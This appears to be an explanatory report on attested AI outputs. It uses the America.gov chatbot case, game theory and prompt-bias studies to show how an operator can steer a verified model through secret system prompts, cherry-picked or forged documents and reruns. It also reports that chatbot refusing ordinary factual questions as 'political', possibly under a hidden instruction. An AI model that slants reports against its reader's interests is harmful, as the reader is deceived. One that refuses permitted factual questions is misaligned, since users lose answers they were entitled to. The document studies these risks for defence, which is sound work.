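# Unattested inputs to attested AI reports: prompts, retrieved documents and context

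## What an attested AI report proves

An attested AI report is a text from an AI model that comes with hardware-signed evidence of which model produced it. The evidence comes from remote attestation, a security technique that cloud customers use to check what software is running on machines they do not own. It removes the reader's doubt about whether the organisation behind the report ran the model it names. But the organisation may still have chosen the instructions, documents and question that the model read. Cryptography and the economic theory of persuasion both bear on how much this choice helps someone who wants to persuade the reader, and how much of it further signatures could remove.

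### The America.gov chatbot

On 29 September 2026 the White House launched America.gov, a chatbot that answers questions about federal services in plain language. *America.gov AI chatbot contradicted Trump, then dodged politics* (Stan, 2026) reports that the General Services Administration (GSA), a federal agency, runs the site and that the White House's National Design Studio built it. The chatbot uses Google's Gemini and Elon Musk's Grok, and its answers draw on about 29,000 government websites.

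Weissert (2026), in *Trump's new AI website America.gov said Biden won 2020*, reported for the Associated Press that the site's chatbot contradicted several of President Trump's claims on its first day. Asked about the 2020 election, it said official federal sources did not show that widespread fraud had changed the outcome. It attributed recent warming largely to human emissions, and it named the Pentagon as the headquarters of the Department of Defense, which Trump has rebranded the Department of War. The answers began to change while Trump was still speaking at the launch. When asked about the election again, the chatbot refused to answer "political questions", and it did the same when asked about Trump's impeachments and felony convictions.

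More refusals followed on 30 September. The New Republic's *Trump Reprograms Government AI Chatbot to Stop Fact-Checking His Lies* compares the chatbot's answers from the two days. On the first day, the chatbot answered a question about Trump's budget law with a Congressional Budget Office forecast that the law would cause 10.4 million people to lose their health insurance by 2034. Asked to say in one word whether the law made the poorest Americans poorer and the richest richer, it replied "Yes". Asked about cuts to foreign aid, it gave a study's figure of 4.5 million additional deaths of young children by 2030. The next day, it refused to answer any of the three questions.

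The change was not uniform, though. In *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020*, Lotz (2026) reports that at about 9:15 that morning the chatbot refused to answer questions about the election, the attack on the Capitol and Barack Obama's birthplace. It told a colleague in Arkansas that Biden had won the election, and another colleague, in Florida, found that the response depended on how he framed the question. By the time the article appeared that same day, Lotz was again getting answers like those given at launch. Accounts of 30 September also conflict on inflation. The New Republic reported that the chatbot refused to say whether Trump had inherited the worst inflation in history, while an Agence France-Presse story in The Straits Times, *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026), quoted a flat rebuttal of much the same claim.

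The New Republic inferred from the chatbot's new answers that someone at the GSA had altered it, and Fortune blamed the White House in its headline for Weissert's story. The Straits Times left open whether anyone had adjusted the settings. David Nesting, a former federal technology official whom Lotz interviewed, gave three innocent explanations. A question might be so close to the limit of what the model treats as too political that chance decides whether it answers or refuses. Gemini and Grok might handle the same question differently. Some users might also have received stored copies of earlier answers, which the site can keep for up to two hours. Rumman Chowdhury, who directs an organisation for AI evaluation, agreed that chance was a possible explanation, but added that the guardrails could be pulling the output towards what the president or his party wants. The GSA did not immediately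 respond to questions about the guardrails, and the White House said only that the site would "continue to be updated". Officials appear to have given no explanation by 7 October.

Several refusals opened with the same words, "I do not provide political commentary", and ended with a phrase fitted to the question, such as "estimates of deaths from legislation". A filter that swaps in one fixed message would not vary the ending, so a model probably wrote them under some instruction. The instruction could have been new on 30 September, or it could have been there from the start and taken effect only some of the time. A handful of single answers from different users are not enough to tell which.

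### What goes into a report

These explanations involve different parts of the system, and any AI report depends on the same parts. The weights are the numbers, usually billions of them, that training sets and that make one model different from another. The developer produces them, as Google does for Gemini. An organisation that runs a model with openly published weights can also retrain them for its own purposes.

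Everything else that shapes the answer, apart from the decoding settings described below, is an input. Inputs reach the model as text, or as images and sound if the model accepts them. Software around the model joins them into a single sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, with markers separating the parts.

The system prompt usually comes first and contains standing instructions on role, tone and forbidden subjects. The operator (whoever runs the service) normally writes it, and users normally do not see it. When Lotz asked the America.gov chatbot about its guardrails, it replied that it could not share its internal instructions.

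Retrieved documents are passages that a search step selects from a collection and gives to the model. One party writes the documents, and another decides which collection to search and how to rank the results. Federal agencies write the pages that America.gov's chatbot draws on, so an agency can change an answer by rewriting a page, without touching the chatbot. Moynihan, who writes about technology in government, found in *America.gov* that the site was basically reliable but expected it to become less so as the administration changes those pages.

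The user input is the question, which the reader types when using a public chatbot. When one organisation prepares a report for another, the organisation that wants something from the reader may have typed the question, and the reader may never see the wording.

Earlier turns are the conversation so far, and some services add notes stored from previous conversations. A standard language model retains nothing between answers, so the surrounding software resends the history each time. Whoever runs that software can shorten or edit the history.

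The model uses this sequence to calculate a score for every token that might come next. The decoding settings, which either the operator or the developer who calls the model sets, determine how the software chooses a token from those scores. The best-known setting is temperature. If a token has score z and the temperature is T, the software picks that token with a probability proportional to e^(z/T). Suppose there are only two possible next tokens, one that begins an answer with score 2 and one that begins a refusal with score 1. The software picks the answer 73% of the time at a temperature of 1, 88% of the time at 0.5, and almost always as the temperature approaches zero. Two users can therefore send identical inputs to identical weights, and one can get an answer while the other gets a refusal. Nesting's first explanation is of this kind.

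The operator also controls any filters and caches around the model. A filter may block a question before the model reads it or replace the model's answer afterwards, and a cache may return an old answer without running the model.

### Remote attestation

Remote attestation relies on a protected environment, a part of a computer that the processor isolates from the rest of the machine. The processor encrypts the environment's memory so that neither the machine's owner nor its operating system can read or alter what is running inside. Intel, AMD and Nvidia sell data-centre chips with this feature, and Nvidia's chips matter here because large models run mainly on graphics processors.

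When the environment starts, the processor computes a measurement, which is a hash of the code and data it has loaded. A hash is a short string, often 256 or 384 bits, that a fixed public procedure derives from a file of any size. Changing one character of the file produces an unrelated hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash.

Weights need an extra step because they can run to hundreds of gigabytes and usually load from storage after the environment has started, too late for the first measurement. The code that loads them, which the processor has already measured, hashes them as it reads them. It can then stop if the hash differs from an expected value written into the code, or it can add the hash to a running record. To add an item with hash w, the processor replaces the record's old value R with H(R, w), the hash of R and w together. The final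 value depends on every item and their order, and software running later cannot remove an item.

The verifier, who may be the report's reader or someone the reader trusts, requests an attestation by sending a nonce, a random number used only once. The processor puts the nonce and the measurements into a single statement and signs it with a private key that never leaves the chip. The signed statement is the attestation. The verifier uses the manufacturer's certificates to confirm that the key belongs to a genuine processor. Without the nonce, an operator could record an attestation in March, change the software in April and keep presenting the March attestation.

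The verifier now has an authentic hash, and the last step is to compare it with a known value to learn what it stands for. For the software, that value can come from published source code, if anyone who compiles the code gets the same file and therefore the same hash. For the weights, the developer can publish the hash of each model it releases, even if it keeps the weights secret. If the organisation under examination supplies the known value, the verifier learns only that the organisation ran what it says it ran, which might be a model it recently retrained to give favourable answers.

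An attestation describes an environment, so the reader needs a way to link it to a particular report. In one common arrangement, the software in the environment creates a signing key when it starts, and the processor includes a hash of the public key in the attestation. A signature from that key on a report then shows that the text came from that environment and hasn't been edited since. Whether the signature should also cover the request that led to the report is discussed later, under per-answer receipts.

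### What the check covers

If all of this succeeds, and the verifier has checked both the weights and the configuration (the software and the settings loaded with it), the reader knows that the named model wrote the report, rather than a cheaper or specially trained substitute. The reader also knows which program prepared the text for the model, and any filter, default temperature or system prompt that was part of the configuration. A hash identifies the model and its configuration but doesn't show whether the model is good at the task.

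The question arrives after the measurement, and so do any earlier turns and stored notes. Retrieved documents nearly always arrive afterwards too, because the search depends on the question. An operator could load a fixed collection at the start and have the software measure it, but this is awkward if the collection changes daily. The system prompt can arrive before or after the measurement. If an operator writes it into a measured configuration file, changing it changes the measurement. But many services let the developer send it with each request, often with a temperature the developer chooses, and then the same attestation is compatible with any number of system prompts.

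If America.gov had used attested environments and signed answers, its users could have determined whether Gemini or Grok wrote a given answer, and so tested one of Nesting's three explanations. A new instruction in a measured configuration file would have changed the measurement, though no one could have learned what the instruction was from the hash alone. A new instruction sent with each request, or a rewritten page on an agency's website, would have left no trace.

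### The seller and the buyer

A smaller case makes it possible to put numbers on this. A seller has a used machine and sends a prospective buyer an AI report on its condition. Of machines of this kind 30% are sound, and both parties know it. The buyer buys only if at least 50% sure that this particular machine is sound. With no report the buyer stays at 30% and declines, so the seller needs a report that raises the buyer's confidence, and wants one whether the machine is sound or not. (The exact payoffs come with the game itself, in the next section.)

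The seller is the sender, meaning the party that runs the AI system, chooses some or all of its inputs and wants the reader to act in a certain way. The buyer is the receiver, who reads the report and decides what to do. The seller uses a protected environment to run a well-known model that neither of them trained, and sends the attestation with the report. The buyer confirms that the model's weights are the published ones, but the seller may still have written the system prompt, chosen which service records the model read and worded the question.

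In one respect the buyer is worse off than the users of America.gov, who typed their own questions and noticed a change by comparing answers with one another. The buyer has one report, on someone else's question, and nothing to compare it with.

Researchers have more than once extracted signing keys from processors of this type, and someone with a stolen key can sign any measurement. From here on, this report assumes that the hardware signature is sound and that the buyer, or someone the buyer trusts, has checked it. The seller could then mislead the buyer only through the inputs and the choice of which report to send.

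## Why fixing the model does not fix the report

The buyer in the previous section can be sure which model wrote the seller's report, but knows that the seller chose what the model read. Whether such a report can change the buyer's mind depends largely on whether the seller could still choose those inputs after learning if the machine was sound.

In the example, the seller earns 1 from a sale and 0 otherwise, whatever the machine's condition. The buyer gains 1 by buying a sound machine, loses 1 by buying a faulty one and gets 0 by declining. The buyer therefore prefers to buy if it believes the machine is more than 50% likely to be sound, and is indifferent at exactly 50%. The seller knows the machine's condition when it sends the report, but the buyer doesn't and uses Bayes' rule to update its initial belief of 30% based on the report.

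### Persuasion and cheap talk

In Bayesian persuasion, a model that Kamenica and Gentzkow set out in 2011, a sender picks a reporting rule that gives the probability of each message in each state of the world. The receiver learns the rule. The sender then learns the facts and has to follow the rule. Strategic commitment means that the sender cannot change how facts turn into reports after learning the facts.

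*Algorithmic Bayesian Persuasion* (Dughmi and Xu, 2016) explains Bayesian persuasion with Kamenica and Gentzkow's example of a prosecutor and a judge. One defendant in three is guilty, and the prosecutor wants as many convictions as possible. The prosecutor does best by claiming guilt whenever the defendant is guilty and just under half the time when the defendant is innocent. The judge knows this policy and still convicts after every claim, because a claim makes guilt slightly more likely than not. The judge therefore convicts just under two-thirds of defendants.

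The seller can do the same. Suppose it commits to recommending every sound machine and a fraction q of the faulty ones. After a recommendation, the buyer believes the machine is sound with probability

0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7q),

which is at least 0.5 as long as q is no more than 3/7. With q = 3/7 the seller recommends 60% of all machines and sells every one it recommends. It need not toss coins to do this. A pass mark low enough to let through the least worn 3/7 of the faulty machines has the same effect. No other rule does better, because at least half of the machines sold must be sound, and only 30% of all machines are.

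The buyer's expected gain is zero, because half of the recommended machines are faulty and the gains and losses cancel. If the seller committed to full disclosure instead, it would sell only the 30% of machines that are sound, and the buyer's expected gain would be 0.3.

In cheap talk, which Crawford and Sobel introduced in 1982, the sender cannot commit in advance to how it will report. It learns the facts and then sends whatever message suits it, without penalty. If one message led to a sale more often than the others, the seller would send it whether or not the machine was sound. So all the messages the seller sends must lead to a sale equally often. If that rate were above zero, the buyer would have to be at least 50% sure that the machine was sound after every one of them. But the buyer's beliefs must average 30% across all messages, so the probability of a sale is 0.

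A seller with a sound machine suffers from this as much as anyone, because the seller of a faulty machine would copy any message they could send. Dughmi and Xu note that economists often justify the commitment assumption by arguing that a sender in repeated dealings has long-term credibility to protect. Someone selling one used machine to a stranger has little such credibility at stake.

### A fixed model with free inputs

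Attestation prevents the seller from changing how the model turns inputs into text, but it does not supply the missing commitment, because a fixed procedure is only as informative as its inputs. Perez-Richet and Skreta (2022), in *Test Design under Falsification*, give the example of car makers whose software recognised an emissions test and cut the car's emissions while the test ran, so they did not need to interfere with the testing equipment.

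Write θ for the machine's condition, x for everything the model reads and m for the report. The model is a fixed map f(m | x), which gives the probability of each report for each input. (It is a probability because the decoding settings usually leave something to chance.) The seller's choice of inputs is another map, t(x | θ). The buyer's evidence depends on the two combined:

P(m | θ) = Σₓ t(x | θ) f(m | x).

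Attestation fixes the model f, but the seller still chooses the input t. If the buyer sees only the report, and the seller can supply any input at no cost whether the machine is sound or faulty, then the report can't produce any sales. In either case, the seller can, for instance, type the same prompt and attach the same service record, genuine or not.

The proof is short. Let a(m) be the probability that the buyer buys after reading m. The chance of a sale when the model reads x is then

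A(x) = Σₘ f(m | x) a(m).

The seller picks an input that makes A(x) as large as possible. Call this maximum A*. (It exists because a model can read only so many tokens, so the number of possible inputs is finite, if enormous.) The seller of a sound machine reaches A*, and so does the seller of a faulty one, because the same inputs are open to both. They may use different inputs to get there. Either way, sound and faulty machines sell at the same rate, and the share of sound machines among those sold is

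0.3A* / (0.3A* + 0.7A*) = 0.3.

But the buyer buys only when at least 50% sure that the machine is sound, so at least half of the machines sold must be sound. The two statements can both be true only if nothing is sold, so A* = 0.

The argument holds for any f. A more capable or more scrupulous model doesn't help, because it would still be reporting on a forged service record. Perez-Richet and Skreta reach the same conclusion in a model where the receiver knows and trusts the test but an agent can secretly falsify what goes into it. When falsification costs nothing, the outcome of every test is uninformative, and the receiver acts as she would have without one. They also show that it makes no real difference whether the agent chooses the falsification before or after learning the state, because the receiver can't see a change of plan and so can't react to it.

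### Where the result stops holding

The proof assumes that inputs cost the seller the same for a faulty machine as for a sound one, but they often cost more for a faulty one. Suppose that forging sound records for a faulty machine costs the seller half the profit on a sale, and that the model recommends every machine whose records look sound. In equilibrium, sellers forge records for 3/7 of the faulty machines and the buyer acts on half of the recommendations. At that rate, a seller with a faulty machine does equally well by forging or not forging. A machine is recommended with probability 0.6, so it is sold with probability 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. The buyer still gains nothing on average, because half of the recommended machines are faulty.

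The buyer would do better with a model that recommended only half of the machines with sound-looking records, chosen at random. Forging a record would then cost the seller half the profit on a sale and give at most a 50% chance of making one, so the seller would have no reason to forge, and every recommendation would be reliable. Sales would fall to 0.15, and the buyer's expected gain would rise to 0.15. Attestation helps here because it stops the seller from switching to a model that recommends more machines, but the scheme also fails if the seller can rerun the model in private until it recommends the machine.

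Perez-Richet and Skreta work out the best test for the receiver when the state can take any value in a range and bigger falsifications cost more. The pass mark is higher than the standard the receiver cares about. Candidates who meet that standard but fall short of the pass mark exaggerate enough to reach it. Candidates below the standard find this too expensive, sometimes only because the test passes a few of them anyway. If falsification costs enough, the receiver approves exactly the right candidates. Lower costs leave her worse off, and the test becomes useless as they approach zero.

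A seller may be unable to obtain some inputs for a faulty machine, such as an independent inspector's certificate that the machine is sound. This protects the buyer less than it might seem if the buyer sees only the report, because the seller needs only an input that makes the model write the same report. A system prompt telling the model to mention a certificate may be enough. The important question is whether the highest A(x) that a seller can reach is lower for a faulty machine than for a sound one. That is an empirical question about how much prompts can change a model's output, which the next section covers.

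The proof also assumes that the seller wants a sale whatever the machine's condition. A warranty can change this. If the seller pays w in repairs for each faulty machine it sells, selling one brings in 1 − w. The result still holds when w is below 1, because the seller still wants to sell. When w is above 1, it would rather not sell a faulty machine, so the buyer can believe what the seller says without any attestation.

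Crawford and Sobel studied milder conflicts. In the standard version of their model, the state is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The receiver wants to choose an action equal to the state, and the sender wants the action to be higher by a fixed bias b. For example, the state could be a machine's condition and the action the price the buyer pays. With b = 0.1, the seller can credibly tell the buyer in a single message only whether the condition is above or below 0.3. The buyer pays 0.15 after the bad message and 0.65 after the good one. At a condition of exactly 0.3, the seller would like 0.4, which is equally far from both prices. Below 0.3 it prefers the lower price, and above 0.3 the higher one, so it has no reason to misreport.

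When the buyer has more than two actions, free inputs can carry information even if the seller cares only about making a sale. Suppose the seller has two machines, each sound with probability 30% independently of the other, and the buyer wants at most one. The seller names the sound machine if exactly one is sound, and picks at random otherwise. The named machine is then sound whenever at least one of them is, which has probability 1 − 0.7² = 0.51, so the buyer buys it. The seller makes a sale every time and, if it earns the same on either machine, has no motive to name the wrong one. Cheap talk alone is enough for this, so an attested model adds nothing.

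### The model as a mediator

In 1982 Roger Myerson analysed communication through a mediator, who receives a message from the sender and passes one on to the receiver. The mediator knows only what the sender tells it. It commits in advance to a rule, possibly a random one, for turning the sender's message into its own, and the receiver is free to ignore the result. An attested model whose inputs the seller chooses freely and in secret is a mediator in this sense, and f is its rule. Perez-Richet and Skreta point out the same equivalence for their tests.

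*The Bounds of Mediated Communication* (Corrao and Dai, 2024) examines how much a mediator can help. It assumes that the sender cares only about the receiver's action and that the mediator chooses its rule to benefit the sender. The sender then does at least as well with a mediator as with cheap talk, and at least as well with strategic commitment as with a mediator. The paper's main comparison shows that a mediator can match commitment only where cheap talk also matches it. In the single-machine example, commitment yields 0.6 and cheap talk yields 0, so no mediator could reach 0.6, whatever its rule.

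Their condition for what a mediator can achieve also explains why the seller earns nothing in the single-machine example. Across all the messages the receiver might get, the sender's payoff must have zero covariance with the receiver's belief. Otherwise the sender would gain by misreporting the state to the mediator. In the example, the seller earns something only when the buyer's belief is high, so any sales would make the covariance positive.

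Mediation can help when the sender wants the receiver to be optimistic but not too optimistic. Corrao and Dai give the example of a seller for whom higher expectations raise demand but damage its reputation if the product falls short. On their numbers, the seller likes a belief of 75% and dislikes certainty. Suppose the prior is again 30%, and the seller tells an advertising agency whether the product is good. If the seller says yes, then 53% of the time the agency sends a message that makes the buyer certain the product is good, and 47% of the time it sends one that leaves the buyer 75% sure. If the seller says no, the agency sends the 75% message 7% of the time and otherwise reveals that the product is bad. Either answer gives the seller the same expected payoff, so it may as well tell the truth. The seller does better than with cheap talk but gets only a sixth of what strategic commitment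 would bring.

This requires randomness. If a model always gives the same output for the same input, a sender who can choose the input freely is in effect choosing the output, which is cheap talk. Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues (2009), in *Mediation, arbitration and negotiation*, reach a similar conclusion for Crawford and Sobel's model, where the sender's preferences do depend on the state. A mediator who merely relays or censors adds nothing, since the informed party could do that alone, and the best mediators add noise. They also find that mediation is strictly better than direct conversation over several rounds only when the sender's bias is between 1/8 and 1/2. Below that range conversation does just as well, and above it neither achieves anything.

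A language model running at a non-zero temperature adds noise, but there is no reason to expect that noise to be the right kind. The agency's percentages have to fit the seller's payoffs exactly, and the randomness in a model's wording may not affect its recommendation at all.

Laboratory evidence suggests that people get some of the benefit in practice. In *Mediated Talk*, Blume, Lai and Lim (2019) had participants communicate directly or through a mediator. Senders who talked directly drifted towards sending the same message in every state, while those who used a mediator drifted towards sending different messages in different states. The difference in payoffs was moderate. Senders also revealed more than the theory predicts in the early rounds of direct talk, and less than it predicts throughout mediated talk.

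### What binding has to supply

Suppose now that the buyer receives the inputs along with the report. The model's output depends on the machine's condition only through what the model read, so P(m | x, θ) = f(m | x), and Bayes' rule gives

P(sound | x, m) = P(sound | x).

The report would add no evidence about the machine for a buyer who fully understood the inputs, but few buyers do. A report can save the buyer from reading 400 pages of maintenance logs. It can also add information from the model's training, for instance that a certain pattern of vibration readings tends to come before a bearing fails. This is evidence about what the logs mean, and the attestation gives the buyer a reason to rely on it by identifying the model it came from.

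Showing the buyer the inputs isn't enough, because a seller can forge a service record for the buyer as easily as for the model. The report is reliable evidence about the machine only if the seller cannot control t(x | θ) once they know θ, and the buyer knows roughly what t is. Instructions raise different problems from documents.

Instructions, such as the system prompt and the question, shouldn't depend on the machine's condition, so the seller must fix them before learning that condition. The buyer, or someone the buyer trusts, must also know what the instructions are. Otherwise, a seller could choose a prompt in January that tells the model to recommend every machine, then claim in March that the report came from a balanced prompt. The buyer couldn't tell the difference, and the earlier proof would apply again.

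The report relies on documents for evidence of the machine's condition, so their contents should depend on the machine and the people who inspected it. Each document has to be authentic, meaning that it comes unaltered from the source it names. The file also has to be complete, meaning that nothing belonging to a stated set is missing. If a machine passed three inspections and failed two, the seller could supply only the three it passed. Each document would be authentic, but the file would look just like that of a sound machine with three inspections. The seller also has to state the set before knowing the results, since it could otherwise define the set to exclude the failures.

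A signature that covers the inputs reveals later changes to them, much like the detection technologies that Perez-Richet and Skreta study. They find that when falsification costs nothing, detecting it is the only way to give the receiver useful information. But a signature can't by itself show that a document was true before the model read it, or that the seller handed over the whole file.

If the seller meets all these requirements, it gains the strategic commitment it lacked, and the seller is the first to benefit. It can openly choose a prompt with a lenient pass mark that recommends every sound machine and 3/7 of the faulty ones. The buyer reads and understands the prompt but buys anyway, so the sale probability returns to 0.6 while the buyer's expected gain stays at zero. To gain anything, the buyer needs a say in the instructions or access to documents that reveal more than the recommendation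 does.

### Tampering some of the time

Real arrangements will fall between free and fully bound inputs. Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin (2019), in *Persuasion via Weak Institutions*, model a sender who announces a reporting rule that holds only with some probability. The rest of the time, the sender learns the facts and chooses the message freely. The receiver knows how likely this is but can't tell whether a given message followed the rule. The sender in this model interferes with the output, not the input, but the effect is the same if, for every report the sender might want, there is some input that produces it.

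Let χ be the probability that nobody has tampered with the inputs, which doesn't depend on the machine's condition. A seller who can tamper always gets a recommendation. Otherwise, the announced rule recommends every sound machine and a fraction q of the faulty ones. The model therefore recommends a faulty machine with probability (1 − χ) + χq, and the buyer follows recommendations only if this probability is at most 3/7. Even if the rule never recommends a faulty machine (q = 0), the buyer follows recommendations only if χ ≥ 4/7.

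Above that threshold, the seller loses nothing from the possibility of tampering, because it can compensate by tightening the announced rule to q = 1 − 4/(7χ), which keeps the sale probability at 0.6. With 80% of inputs untampered, for example, the announced rule recommends 2/7 of the faulty machines, and tampering supplies the remaining recommendations. At χ = 4/7, the rule can't recommend any faulty machines. Below 4/7, recommendations are false too often for any rule to compensate, so the buyer ignores them all and the sale probability drops straight to 0.

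Lipnowski and colleagues show that such collapses are common. In a model with finitely many states and actions, if commitment has any value, then for some prior, some small loss of credibility causes a sudden drop in the sender's payoff. The drop rarely happens at full credibility, and only if the sender's best outcome requires the receiver to rule out some state completely. A buyer who insisted on certainty would be such a case, since the slightest chance of tampering would end all sales.

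The effect of tampering also depends on which machines it involves. Lipnowski and colleagues find that credibility is worth most to the sender in bad states, and the example shows why. Tampering with a sound machine's inputs changes nothing, because the announced rule recommends the machine anyway. The condition that at least 4/7 of inputs be untampered therefore applies to the faulty machines. Suppose that 65% of all reports are clean, which is above 4/7, but all the tampering involves faulty machines. The other 35% then cover half of the faulty machines, which is more than 3/7, and sales collapse. An audit that measures only the overall rate of tampering would miss this.

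Weaker credibility can even help the receiver. In an example from Lipnowski and colleagues, a firm considers investing in a country whose economy is good or bad with equal probability. The firm invests 1 if it is at least 75% sure that the economy is good, nothing if it is less than 25% sure, and 1/2 otherwise. A policymaker who wants as much investment as possible commissions a report from the central bank. If the bank is fully credible, the best report for the policymaker leaves the firm either 75% or 25% sure, with equal probability. The firm invests 1 or 1/2 accordingly, and its expected profit is 1/8. Now suppose the bank gives in to the policymaker one time in three. The firm will then follow a recommendation to invest 1 only if the bank fully reveals a bad economy whenever it is free to do so. As a result, the firm learns for certain in a third of all cases that it should not invest,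 and its expected profit rises to 1/6.

The buyer of the machine can't benefit in this way. Even with full credibility, the seller's best rule is to recommend every sound machine, so a buyer who sees a report without a recommendation already knows that the machine is faulty. The threat of tampering therefore can't make the seller reveal any further bad news.

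## How far inputs alone can move the same model

The proof in the previous section assumed that the seller of a faulty machine can find inputs that make the attested model write as persuasive a report as any sound machine would get. Experiments can test whether inputs change real models' outputs that much. Most experiments compare average outputs under a few fixed prompts, which understates what a seller can achieve by trying many inputs and keeping whichever works best.

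### Slanted instructions

A sender can slant a report without getting any facts wrong. In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (2026), Shu, Karell and colleagues had 1,912 people in the United States read about the Seattle General Strike of 1919 and the student protests of 1968 that led universities to set up ethnic studies departments. Some read Wikipedia's text. Others read a summary by OpenAI's GPT-4o, which the researchers had told to write as a historian and teacher or seeded with liberal or conservative opinions from survey data. The summaries differed in framing but were all accurate. Participants then gave their views on related issues, such as when strikes are appropriate, and the researchers scored these from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

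The average score was 3.47 after Wikipedia, 3.57 after the default summaries, 3.67 after the liberal ones and 3.36 after the conservative ones. In standard deviations, the differences from Wikipedia were 0.14, 0.28 and −0.13. The liberal summaries moved liberal, moderate and conservative readers, while the conservative ones had a statistically significant effect only on conservatives. Changing GPT-4o's instructions could therefore move readers by 0.31 points, about a third of one step on the scale. That effect is small, but it might be larger for reports about an AI, because people probably hold firmer views on strikes than on a machine they have never seen. The default summaries also shifted opinion, so an unslanted prompt doesn't guarantee a neutral report.

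In *Position is Power*, Neumann, Zafar and colleagues (2025) told six commercial models, either in the system prompt or in the user's message, that the user belonged to one of 50 demographic groups, and asked for a description of each group. A classifier scored how negative each description was, from 0 to 1. For each group described, they measured the gap between the most and least negative descriptions across all the user groups. On average, this gap was wider when the system prompt stated the user's group, by 0.34 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 0.20 for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 0.13 for GPT-4o. GPT-4o mini showed no difference. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote that centrists "serve to maintain the status quo" when the system prompt identified the user as a socialist, but that they draw ideas from both left and right when the user's message did so.

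The models ranked four candidates for a scarce resource in each of 40 scenarios, and these decisions changed too. In a scenario about organ transplants, Gemini 1.5 Pro ranked the candidates A, C, B, D when the system prompt identified the user as Black, and A, B, C, D when the user's message gave the same information.

The title attributes these effects to position, but the system prompt that named the user's group also included an instruction to answer in a way that "stays true to the nature of this identity". The user's message contained no such instruction, so the comparison mixes the effects of position and the extra instruction. The distinction hardly matters for a seller, since whoever writes the system prompt controls both.

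### Picking the best prompt

*Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to measuring the best result a sender can find. Social scientists use language models to label texts, for example as economically left-wing or right-wing, and then test whether the labels differ between groups, such as Conservative and Labour manifestos. The researchers repeated 37 labelling tasks with 18 models and five to seven plausible prompts per task. They used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses and compared each conclusion with the one drawn from human labels. A seller could do something similar by having a model label thousands of log entries as minor or serious, then reporting that this machine has no more serious faults than others of its kind.

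The first two columns below show how often at least one combination of model and prompt led to the wrong conclusion. The last column, also from Baumann and colleagues, shows how often GPT-4o was wrong on average when nobody chose the prompt to suit the result.

| Wrong conclusion | Any of 18 models, any prompt | Any of the seven best models, any prompt | GPT-4o, average over prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
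| An effect where there is none | 94% | 70% | 26% |
| No effect where there is one | 98% | 68% | 32% |
| An effect in the opposite direction | 68% | 20% | 4% |

Attestation takes away the seller's choice of model. None of these columns shows the effect of choosing the prompt alone, but the last two put limits on it. Choosing the prompt for GPT-4o works at least as well as using the average prompt, and no better than also choosing among seven models that include GPT-4o. The seller of a faulty machine needs to hide a real difference, and with GPT-4o alone the prompts in the study could do that in somewhere between 32% and 68% of cases. They could reverse a real difference in only 4% to 20%.

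Of the variance explained by one of the study's regressions, 0.1% comes from whether the prompt included worked examples and 0.01% from how detailed the prompt was, compared with 2.5% from the choice of model and 7.7% from the accuracy of the labels. This is evidence that adding examples or detail won't prevent wrong conclusions. It is little evidence of what a sender could gain by trying one wording after another, because the regression explains only 15% of the total variance and has no term for the wording of individual prompts.

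The prompts in this study were ones that a researcher could defend publicly. A seller who can keep the prompt secret has many more to choose from, including a direct instruction to label every fault as minor. However, errors were most common when the human labels gave a p-value close to 0.05, the usual threshold for statistical significance. In those cases, the risk of a false positive approached 70%. Publicly defensible prompts should therefore help a seller most when the machine's records are ambiguous.

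### Choosing true documents

*MillStone* (Triedman and Shmatikov, 2025) kept the prompt neutral and varied only the arguments the model read. The study used about 1,000 human-written arguments on 107 issues from Encyclopaedia Britannica's ProCon website, and asked models to choose between two positions on each issue. Models read no arguments, arguments for one side only, three for one side and one for the other, or equal numbers for both. Five models answered on every issue, and four others answered only on the ten that most divided the first five. Each model answered each question 15 times in each of six neutral wordings.

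On some issues, the documents determined the answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku was evenly split on whether to take down historic statues. It supported removal every time after reading only arguments in favour, and opposed it 97% of the time after reading only arguments against. Leaving out a single document could have as large an effect. Llama 3.1 405B always opposed the Affordable Care Act after reading only arguments against it, but opposed it only 7% of the time when the input also contained one argument in favour. For eight of the nine models, a single dissenting argument shifted the share of answers by more than 50 percentage points on at least one issue.

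Other issues left far less room for inputs to change the answers. In 39% of the combinations of model and issue, at least 95% of answers already took the same side before the model had read anything. Each of the five models that answered on every issue also had some issues on which one-sided arguments didn't change its answers. Their overall scores for openness to argument look low, between 5 and 7 out of 100, but the scale gives most weight to reversals caused by balanced or mixed arguments. A model whose answers were unanimous at first, reversed completely whenever it read only opposing arguments, and never reversed otherwise would score 11.

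Triedman and Shmatikov shuffled the arguments because earlier research had found that larger models favour evidence that comes later. A seller would have no reason to shuffle, and could put the best inspection last.

In some experiments, models responded much less to their inputs. In *(Fact) Check Your Bias* (2025), slanted prompts changed the evidence that a fact-checking system based on Llama 3.1 retrieved. About half the documents were unique to one condition, but the system's verdicts shifted by no more than 4%. *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) examines models that search the web and still give outdated answers. They often rely on the snippets in the search results without opening the pages. Giving them the relevant evidence directly makes these failures less common but doesn't eliminate them, because a model can still favour an outdated answer from its training.

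These results are less reassuring for the buyer than they seem, because the models had learned something about the questions in training. Llama 3.1 could reach a conclusion on about half the claims without any evidence. A model learns nothing in training about a particular used machine, so it has no answer of its own to weigh against the seller's file. It may have learned how bearings usually fail, but it depends on the file for everything about this bearing.

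### Models that refuse to mislead

However, the developer may have trained the model not to deceive its readers. Attestation would then help the buyer, because the seller couldn't switch to a model without that training. By the same arithmetic as for tampering, the model would only need to block 4/7 of the attempts to get a recommendation for a faulty machine, provided it recommends every sound machine and the seller can't try again.

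Developers' published rules give this objection some support. Neumann and colleagues describe OpenAI's specification as ranking OpenAI's own messages above those of the company that builds a service, and that company's messages above the user's. Under that ranking, any ban from OpenAI would override a seller's instruction to mislead. But a seller that runs a model with openly published weights on its own hardware writes every message the model reads, so a ban works only if it was trained into the model.

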